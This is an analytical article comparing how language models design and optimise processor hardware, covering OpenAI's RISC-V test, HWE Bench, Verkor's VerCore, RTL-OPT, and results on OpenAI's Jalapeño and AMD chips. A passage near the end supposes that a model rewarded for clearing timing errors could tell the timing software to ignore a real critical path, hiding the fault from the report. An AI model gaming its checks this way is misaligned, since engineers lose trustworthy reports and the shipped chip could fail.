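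A fairer human reference would be an engineer who starts from the same core, has 45 attempts and sees the same measurements. No one has run that comparison, so the table shows that models can beat a good public design on speed, but not whether they can beat an engineer who is also optimizing for speed.

Human designs such as NaxRiscv do far more work per cycle, but the benchmark's rules exclude cores that can start several instructions at once. Outside the benchmark, AI agents in Itoh and Kadomoto's human-supervised project have since passed NaxRiscv's 5.02 repetitions per second per megahertz. The project's final core reached 5.61 in October 2026, though with a different FPGA and memory setup.

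The earlier run that AI Beat described shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts. In just under ten hours, the agents tried 73 changes and kept ten. The final core reached 577 repetitions per second at 199 MHz, faster than any entry in the May table, and did 13% more work per cycle than VexRiscv. One successful change made the core predict that every backward branch will jump, which is usually right because programs repeat loops by jumping backward. Another moved division out of the main arithmetic circuit into a separate unit that takes several cycles. This halved the number of lookup tables because the synthesis software could then simplify both parts.

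Most proposals failed, even though a model had selected each one as worth trying. A model with one run of 112,000 tokens can test only a few such ideas, so OpenAI's main comparison probably understates what the same models could achieve with more time. Even GPT-5.5, the oldest of the five models OpenAI tested, produced a much faster core that passed formal proofs when it had 45 attempts. The project's author considers the checking software harder to build than the agents, and a company that wanted to repeat this on its own processor would have to build that software first.

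### From 219 words to a layout

HWE Bench lays out each core for an existing FPGA. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system of the same name, from the start-up Verkor, that goes further. It directs language models through every step from written requirements to the layout file that a factory would need. In 12 hours, the system designed a RISC-V core named VerCore.

The 219-word requirements specified a five-stage pipeline that executes instructions in order and supports multiplication but not division. The core had to average no more than 1.5 cycles per instruction. The target clock speed was 1.6 gigahertz (GHz), and the CoreMark score was to be as high as possible. The system also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

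The agent first wrote a plan and checked it by tracing short programs through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote the RTL in modules and tested each one separately. When it ran whole programs on the assembled core, the results sometimes differed from Spike's. In one case, the third value the core stored went into register 5 instead of register 2. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the core had jumped correctly but had also executed an instruction after the jump that it should have discarded.

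Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on the clock speed. It laid out the core, found the slowest path, changed the RTL and ran the tests again. One version of the core lost one cycle after each jump and another lost two. The one-cycle version needed an extra comparison on its critical path, which could have slowed the clock enough to cancel the benefit. The agent took both versions to layout and found that the one-cycle version could still run fast enough. OpenAI's test involves the same kind of choice, but its models' designs never reach layout, where the effect on clock speed can be checked.

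VerCore's layout met its timing at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and its CoreMark score was 3,261. That is about 2.20 repetitions per second per megahertz, slightly less than HWE Bench's starting core and 14% less than VexRiscv, so VerCore is an ordinary five-stage design whose high score comes mainly from its clock speed. That speed is a forecast because it depends on ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, and no factory makes chips with ASAP7's exact cells.

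Krishna and colleagues compare VerCore's CoreMark score with that of an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. The comparison favors VerCore because CoreMark is so small that a processor running it rarely waits for memory. Processors wait more often when running larger programs, and VerCore has connections for caches but no caches.

Verkor had not manufactured the core when Tom's Hardware published *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. According to the article, the researchers expect a production chip to still need five to ten human experts to guide the system. Kundu reported in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor planned to show VerCore on an FPGA in July.

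Experts would have had work to do on VerCore too. Krishna and colleagues found that the models sometimes read Verilog as if its lines ran one after another. One model concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the critical path, and it corrected this mistake only after seeing the timing report. The wording of the requirements also affected the design. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a core that was much slower at branches. The wording of OpenAI's requirements could similarly affect the results of its specification task, which is another reason to want to see the prompts.

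VerCore shows that language models could complete the whole sequence once, but a single project doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI's test measures how well they usually do on the middle part of the sequence.

### What the extra tokens pay for

Design Conductor used "many tens of billions" of tokens. Even 20 billion would be about 180,000 times the 112,000 tokens of a run in OpenAI's main comparison. If each of OpenAI's 9,881 runs had used 112,000 tokens, the total would have been 1.1 billion, about an eighteenth of 20 billion.

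In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to take a five-stage RISC-V core to a layout. The core was simpler than those in OpenAI's test, but the layout used the same academic cells. Four runs, one of them for a different core without a pipeline, used about 25 million tokens in total and took just over two and a half hours. Hsu puts the cost at $9.80.

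More than 97% of those tokens were earlier text that the models had to reread at each step. Without this repeated text, the run that designed the pipelined core, tested it and laid it out for an older process used about 257,000 tokens. Moving the design to ASAP7 took another 111,000. These amounts are close to OpenAI's budget, which suggests that much of the difference from Verkor's billions of tokens may come from how tokens are counted. Krishna and colleagues do not say how many of theirs were repeated text.

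But Hsu's count is probably too low. It lists only about 2,500 output tokens for the run that produced the pipelined core, whose main file has 742 lines. At ten tokens a line, that file alone would take about 7,400 tokens. The cost was therefore probably above $9.80, though still a tiny fraction of what tens of billions of tokens would cost.

Hsu's core also leaves out much of what Verkor's agent spent its effort on. It has no multiplier, loses two cycles after a taken branch and has no CoreMark score. Its first ASAP7 layout ran at 1.50 GHz, and a later one could have reached 1.55 GHz, both slightly above VerCore's clock speed. The higher clock speed doesn't make it the faster processor, because a program that multiplies often would need many more instructions. Design Conductor built a fast multiplier, tried several pipelines and took each variant to a layout. A first working layout may take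 little compute, but the search for a better one could continue indefinitely, and Verkor stopped it after a certain number of tokens.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described the costs more clearly in May, after Verkor had rebuilt its system around models released in April. Verification and reaching the required clock speed used the most tokens. The table compares four new designs with VerCore, with tokens weighted by price.

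| Design | Token cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New function for an existing network switch | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Floating-point adder | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | 4 |
| VerTQ, an accelerator for language models | 12 | 6.7 |

The floating-point adder uses only 437 lookup tables but cost twice as much as a whole processor core. The agent generated 918,000 test cases for it, because rounding and extreme values can cause many kinds of errors even in a small adder. Circuit size is therefore a poor predictor of how many tokens a model needs. PicoRV32 and Ibex calculate only with integers, so they avoid this expense.

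Adding a function to the switch cost the least, even though the agent had to work with existing code, the kind of task on which OpenAI's models scored lower. But the engineers had specified the new function down to the width of the counters and the number of adders, whereas OpenAI's rewrite task leaves the model to find the improvement itself.

Some people in the industry had objected that VerCore was easy because public RISC-V cores were probably in the models' training data. Krishna and colleagues call the objection specious. It is reasonable, but VerTQ is better evidence against it than their remark. VerTQ implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model stores while generating text. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, though the agent could still draw on public designs for parts such as multipliers. The agent worked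 for about 80 hours from the research paper and a software version, and its layout for an FPGA reached the required 125 MHz.

There is less evidence that VerTQ is correct. Verkor had too few simulation servers to test it on long texts, so the full simulation covered a context of only 64 tokens. The agent also had to investigate many small differences from the software version. Most came from deliberately reduced precision, but one came from a real fault in the circuit that calculates exponentials.

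The encryption circuit shows how much the best RTL depends on the chip it will run on. For an FPGA, the agent put a central step of the encryption into lookup tables. For ASAP7, it rebuilt that step from gates and spread it over a much deeper pipeline of 60 stages. The user had warned that the FPGA version would be too slow on ASAP7. OpenAI's ranking may similarly depend on the cells that Yosys used, particularly when the cores compared have very different pipelines.

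Krishna and colleagues selected these four designs from a larger set and do not report how many others failed. They found that the agent sometimes set its clock target too high or proposed complicated RTL changes when a small change to the layout scripts would have been enough. Human review was the main bottleneck.

### Power, area and the choice of synthesis tool

OpenAI, HWE Bench and Verkor all made speed the main goal. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also judged power and area in *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization*. Their benchmark, RTL-OPT, contains 36 circuits such as adders, dividers and small controllers. Engineers wrote a working but inefficient version of each circuit, along with an efficient one. A model tries to improve the inefficient version without changing its function.

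In one example, a circuit calculates 10 + 3 × `sel` in every cycle, where `sel` has only 16 possible values. The engineers' version stores the 16 answers in a fixed table, which removes the arithmetic and cuts both area and power by more than a tenth.

Synopsys software formally checks that a model's circuit still matches the original. If the model has changed the timing, for example by adding a pipeline stage, a simulation checks the circuit too. Synthesis then gives estimates of power, area and timing. If a change improves one of these but worsens another, the benchmark counts it as a trade-off.

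Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o-mini preserved the function in 75% of the circuits but improved on the wasteful version in only 19%. DeepSeek R1 preserved the function in 61%, improved on the wasteful version in 42%, and beat the engineers in 14%, or five circuits. Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 both preserved the function in 69%.

These results distinguish caution from skill, which OpenAI's average score can't do. DeepSeek R1 broke more circuits because it changed more. In a sample of 40 faulty designs from all the models, Lu and colleagues found wrong logical conditions, pipelines that delivered results too late, and shared registers that still held old values.

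All four models are much older than those in OpenAI's test, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. Lu and colleagues also criticized earlier work, and that criticism does not depend on the models. They examined 43 pairs of circuits from a benchmark that other researchers had released in 2024, and checked whether the supposedly better version was actually better after synthesis.

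| Result for the "improved" version | Yosys | Synopsys Design Compiler, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 24 | 13 |
| Same | 13 | 21 |
| Worse | 6 | 8 |
| Trade-off | – | 1 |

With Yosys, Lu and colleagues compared only the number of cells, so the comparison could not show trade-offs. Many of the wasteful versions contained steps that no engineer would write, such as adding zero to a number or multiplying it by one. The commercial program removes these steps by itself, so a model gains nothing by deleting them. Yosys leaves more of them in place, so the same deletion looks like an improvement. The older benchmark also did not measure power or timing.

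In RTL-OPT, by contrast, the engineers' version is better for 35 of the 36 circuits with the commercial program's strongest setting and a clock period of 1 nanosecond. With a period of 0.1 nanoseconds, the engineers' version is clearly better for only 24, and the other 12 are trade-offs, because the program then uses more area and power to increase speed.

Which version is smaller can depend on which of the two programs is used. For a circuit that adds or subtracts, the engineers' version is 29% smaller than the wasteful one with the commercial program but 23% larger with Yosys.

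This matters for OpenAI's test because its frequency estimates come from Yosys. A model might get credit for simplifying logic that a commercial program would have simplified anyway, or lose credit for a change that only a commercial program can exploit. The effect is unlikely to explain a doubling of the average score, since a new pipeline changes the number of cycles as well as the clock speed, and synthesis doesn't affect the cycle count. But it could change the order of two designs whose scores differ by a few percent. OpenAI could check by running a sample of the designs through a commercial program and comparing the rankings.

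RTL-OPT's human reference also has a weakness, because the engineers wrote the wasteful versions with particular improvements in mind. A model therefore has to find waste they added on purpose. PicoRV32 and Ibex are real cores that other people designed, and nobody knows in advance how much faster they can become.

The table compares the main choices in these tests.

| Test | Task | Correctness check | Speed measure | Human reference | Token use |
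|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Speed up two small cores or design them anew | Simulation | IPC × frequency estimated by synthesis | None reported | About 112,000 per run in the main comparison |
| *HWE Bench* | Speed up a five-stage core in 15 rounds | Formal proofs and simulation | CoreMark, with clock speed from an FPGA layout | VexRiscv | Not reported |
| Krishna and colleagues (VerCore) | Turn 219 words into a core and its layout | Simulation against Spike | CoreMark, with clock speed from an ASAP7 layout | 2011 Celeron, a loose comparison | Tens of billions for the project |
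| Hsu | Turn a short specification into a simpler core and its layout | 40 test programs, repeated on the gates after layout | Clock speed after layout | None | About 25 million over four runs, mostly repeated text |
| Lu and colleagues (RTL-OPT) | Improve 36 small circuits | Formal comparison, plus simulation if timing changes | Timing after synthesis, alongside power and area | Engineers' version of each circuit | Not reported |

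## What the models did on chips that are being manufactured

OpenAI's November publication also covers two commercial projects, the company's own AI chip, Jalapeño, and processors from AMD. The models' changes to these chips went through checks that no PicoRV32 or Ibex design did. Working Jalapeño chips exist, and AMD has sent some of the changes to a factory. The gains were at most about 15%, much smaller than those possible on PicoRV32, and the models worked with engineers instead of alone.

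### Smaller circuits in Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished language models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design it to train new ones and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. The chip's matrix unit multiplies large tables of numbers. Its vector unit processes lists of numbers, for example by adding them up or converting them to another format.

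The models proposed changes to both units. 雷峰网 listed four kinds: building the same function from different logic, moving work between pipeline stages, sharing hardware between operations, and storing less data between stages. OpenAI gave these results, as 凤凰网 reported:

| Circuit | Reduction in standard-cell area | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About 15% | Cut from two cycles to one |
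| One adder | About 15% | Two cycles, as before |
| Whole vector unit | About 13%, estimated | – |
| Whole matrix unit | About 10%, estimated | – |

Standard-cell area counts gates and registers but usually leaves out large memories and the gaps between cells.

The multiplier became smaller even though it now finishes in one cycle, which normally requires larger, faster gates. One possible reason is that removing a pipeline stage also removes its registers. Multipliers commonly reduce a multiplication to two long numbers and then add them, and registers between these steps may hold both numbers. In a hypothetical multiplier for 11-bit inputs, these could be two 22-bit numbers, or 44 bits in total. At six gates per bit, the registers would take 264 gates. If the rest of the circuit had 1,500 gates, removing the registers would make the multiplier 15% smaller.

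All the logic must then fit within one clock cycle. If each half of the old circuit needed less than half a cycle, the registers were unnecessary and the improvement was fairly easy. Otherwise, the model had to find a faster arrangement that was no larger, which takes more skill. 雷峰网 pointed out that OpenAI has not published the gates before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

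The shorter delay saves more time when each calculation needs the previous result. In a chain of 100 steps that each multiply and then add, with two cycles for the addition, the total falls from 400 cycles to 300. If the old multiplier could accept new numbers every cycle, 100 independent multiplications took 101 cycles and now take 100.

The adder kept its two-cycle delay, so its saving probably came from simpler logic or from moving its pipeline registers to a point with fewer bits to store.

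The estimates for the whole units imply that the models changed much more than these two circuits. If every change saved 15% of a circuit's cell area, the improved circuits would have to make up 87% of the vector unit's cell area to save 13% overall, and 67% of the matrix unit's to save 10%. If they made up less, some changes must have saved more than 15%.

### What working silicon confirms

OpenAI confirmed the improvements during bring-up, the first tests of chips back from the factory, according to 凤凰网. In June, OpenAI (2026) had reported that engineering samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the clock speed and power planned for production. These results address a major limitation of the RISC-V test, in which clock speed was only predicted. The new circuits still worked after layout and manufacturing, well enough to run a language model.

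Bring-up can't measure the 13% and 10% savings, however, because each chip contains only the new version of a circuit. Those figures come from comparing designs, and the press reports don't specify whether OpenAI compared them before or after layout. Working samples also didn't mean the chip was ready for large-scale use. When *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* was published in August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year.

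That publication also reports that, on three models with public weights, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the comparison systems. OpenAI credits this to designing the chip, memory, network and software together. Slightly smaller arithmetic units could account for only a small part of the lead, so the lead is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's models design circuits.

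The development time is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for a high-performance custom chip. The company credits its models with speeding up parts of the work, but it also credits its engineers and Broadcom, which contributed expertise in turning the design into silicon. Without a similar project that used no AI to compare against, nobody can say how many of the saved months were due to the models.

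The circuits in the chip also come from older models than the best ones in the RISC-V test, so the results from silicon are little evidence of what the newest models can do. OpenAI began using a model on the design in early 2025. 凤凰网 identifies it as GPT-4o and 雷峰网 as o3-mini. OpenAI had released both by the beginning of February 2025, so the date doesn't show which is right. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that earlier generations of its models had helped to design the chip, while its latest models were helping to optimise and program it. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, more than two months after the company had shown working samples of the chip.

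### From one unit to the whole chip

A saving in one unit shrinks when it is spread over the whole chip:

saving on the chip = unit's share of the chip × saving in the unit.

If the vector unit takes up a fifth of the chip, a 13% saving in that unit is 2.6% of the whole chip (0.20 × 13%). The table adds a matrix unit and assumes the rest of the chip stays the same. The units' shares of the chip are invented because neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 reported the real ones.

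| Part | Share of chip area | Saving in the part | Saving on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector unit | 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
| Matrix unit | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Memory, connections and everything else | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole chip | 100% | – | 5.6% |

Even 5.6% may be too high, because OpenAI's percentages refer only to standard cells. If these cells fill 60% of the vector unit and memory fills the rest, the unit shrinks by 7.8%, which reduces the chip's area by only 1.6%.

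Designers can also keep the chip the same size and use the freed space for more arithmetic circuits. OpenAI seems to have done at least some of this, since it reported that AI's work on the arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip. If each matrix unit takes 10% less space, 11% more of them fit in the same area. The chip's speed increases by less than 11%, because memory also limits it. A language model first processes the prompt, which mostly needs arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which depends more on how fast data arrive from memory. If arithmetic limits the chip 40% of the time and memory the other 60%, the extra matrix units save only about 4% of the total time.

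OpenAI's models also wrote programs for Jalapeño that ran selected parts of a language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as programs by human experts. OpenAI cautioned that these figures don't apply to the full model. For example, if one part takes 30% of the running time, making it 1.8 times as fast makes the whole program only 1.15 times as fast.

### AMD's 14%

The models had less room to improve AMD's circuits. They rewrote blocks that engineers had already optimised for years in AMD's flagship GPU, a graphics processor also used for AI. 凤凰网 reported that the largest improvement in PPA was 14%. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into the production files for later versions. It also verified improvements of less than 10% in important blocks of its next flagship CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor.

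The 14% is hard to interpret because PPA covers three quantities, and 雷峰网 found no breakdown. All three designs below could count as a 14% improvement, depending on how OpenAI and AMD calculated the figure.

| Method of calculation | Performance | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area alone | Same | Same | 14% lower |
| Power alone | Same | 14% lower | Same |
| Performance ÷ (power × area) | 4.4% higher | 4.4% lower | 4.4% lower |

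In the last row, three improvements of 4.4% each combine into one of about 14%, because 1.044 ÷ (0.956 × 0.956) is about 1.14. If the block fills a tenth of the GPU, the first design shrinks the GPU by 1.4% and the last by only 0.44%.

A faster block raises the chip's clock speed only if it contains the critical path. A 14% gain in one block's speed could therefore raise the clock speed by anywhere from 0% to 14%, and a faster clock wouldn't help a program that is waiting for memory.

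OpenAI reported gains of up to 14%, and only for certain blocks. Ferreira (2026) applied the figure to the whole GPU in the headline *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. That would require an average gain of 14% across all the GPU's parts, including the memories and the connections to other chips.

OpenAI says the collaboration achieved about a year's progress in less than five months. That is at least 2.4 times the usual pace, but the press reports don't include OpenAI's definition of a year's progress or the number of people who worked on the project. For example, if AMD normally had ten engineers on these blocks and this project had 30, the faster progress took up to 150 months of engineering time instead of 120.

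The usual pace may already include help from AI. In January, Synopsys (2026) said that it and AMD had used AI agents and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, in their work on chip design. If AMD had used such methods on the same blocks, the 14% would be what OpenAI's models added beyond those methods.

AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than the percentage. Mistakes are costly to correct after tape-out, so AMD had good reason to check the new circuits thoroughly. The models checked each change with Synopsys software, but 雷峰网 noted that OpenAI did not disclose which equivalence checks it used or how many versions the models tried. Neither OpenAI nor AMD has reported measurements from finished AMD chips, so these changes have not yet been shown to work in silicon, as Jalapeño's circuits have.

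### Why neither kind of result predicts the other

The three sets of results differ in almost every respect.

| | RISC-V test | Jalapeño | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Small public core or written requirements | Circuits for a new chip | Blocks refined for years |
| Work by people | None reported during a run | Engineers worked with the models | Engineers worked with the models |
| Goal | Throughput, with a loose limit on area | Smaller and faster arithmetic circuits | Better PPA |
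| Published result | Average score, with failures counted as zero | Two examples and estimates for two units | Largest gain in the GPU and a range for the CPU |
| Furthest check | Simulation and synthesis | Working silicon | Synopsys tools and AMD's approval for manufacture |

How much a model improves a design depends as much on the design as on the model. PicoRV32 still lacks a pipeline, and adding one is the kind of textbook change that AMD's engineers made long ago. A model that triples PicoRV32's speed might find nothing to improve in an AMD block, and a 3% gain there could require a deeper understanding of the circuit than tripling the speed of PicoRV32.

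The Jalapeño work also required different skills from the RISC-V test, which favours adding parts because extra area isn't penalised below the ceiling. On Jalapeño, the models had to make a circuit do the same arithmetic with fewer gates. Someone who is good at adding useful parts to a small processor may not be good at finding unnecessary ones in a dense arithmetic circuit.

Engineers and checking software can also make an unreliable model useful. If a model proposes 100 changes to a block and 95 fail, the engineers can keep the other five. If those five can be combined and each reduces the block's area by 1%, the block becomes 4.9% smaller, which is an excellent result for a mature design. In the RISC-V test, by contrast, a model that failed in 95% of its runs could not average more than 0.05. Filtering out failures could explain how a model from early 2025 contributed to a working chip,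 even if it would have done badly on its own.

For the same reason, the industrial results don't show how much the models did themselves. Engineers may have chosen the blocks with the most waste, suggested where to look, or repaired promising designs that failed a check. A company could measure the models' contribution by giving two similar teams the same block, Synopsys tools and number of weeks, and letting only one team use a model. OpenAI and AMD have not reported such a comparison.

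AMD could also test whether the RISC-V scores help in choosing a model. It could give all five models the same block and token budget, without help from engineers, and rank them by the improvements that pass its checks. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match with the RISC-V ranking would be unlikely by chance. If the two rankings were very different, a company would learn little about its own projects from the public test.

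### GPT-Synopsys

On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced GPT-Synopsys, a specialised chip-design model it is developing with OpenAI, and a multi-year agreement that makes the two companies preferred partners. OpenAI will license Synopsys' chip-design software. The companies will share the revenue, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*.

An engineer would give the system a goal, such as reducing a block's area without slowing its clock. AI agents would run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat the process. The engineer would then review a design that the tools had already verified.

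OpenAI's models already used Synopsys tools in the AMD project, and the new step is to train a model specifically to operate them. A timing report, for example, lists the paths that are too slow, but a designer still has to decide whether to change the RTL, move gates or accept a slower clock. Training with the tools could reduce mistakes such as the needlessly complicated RTL changes that Krishna and colleagues observed.

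雷峰网 argued that whether this is practical depends on the model's ability to use the reports to narrow its search. Suppose it has 100 versions of a block, each taking ten minutes to synthesise and ten hours to lay out. Laying out every version would take 1,000 hours of computing, while synthesising them all and laying out only the best ten would take about 117. But this would miss a version that looks mediocre after synthesis and turns out best after layout, so the model also has to learn when the early estimates are misleading.

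Training a model on the tools' reports carries a risk too. Engineers can set timing software to ignore a path that never has to deliver its signal within one cycle. A model rewarded for removing timing errors might make the software ignore a path that does have to meet that limit. The error would disappear from the report, but the finished chip could fail at full speed. Engineers would have to review the instructions the model gives the tools as well as the circuit it designs.

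Synopsys would earn money from the model that produces the designs and also supply the software that checks them. Its customers could check a sample of the designs with another company's tools, especially before the first tape-outs. In late November, 雷峰网 described GPT-Synopsys as still in development.
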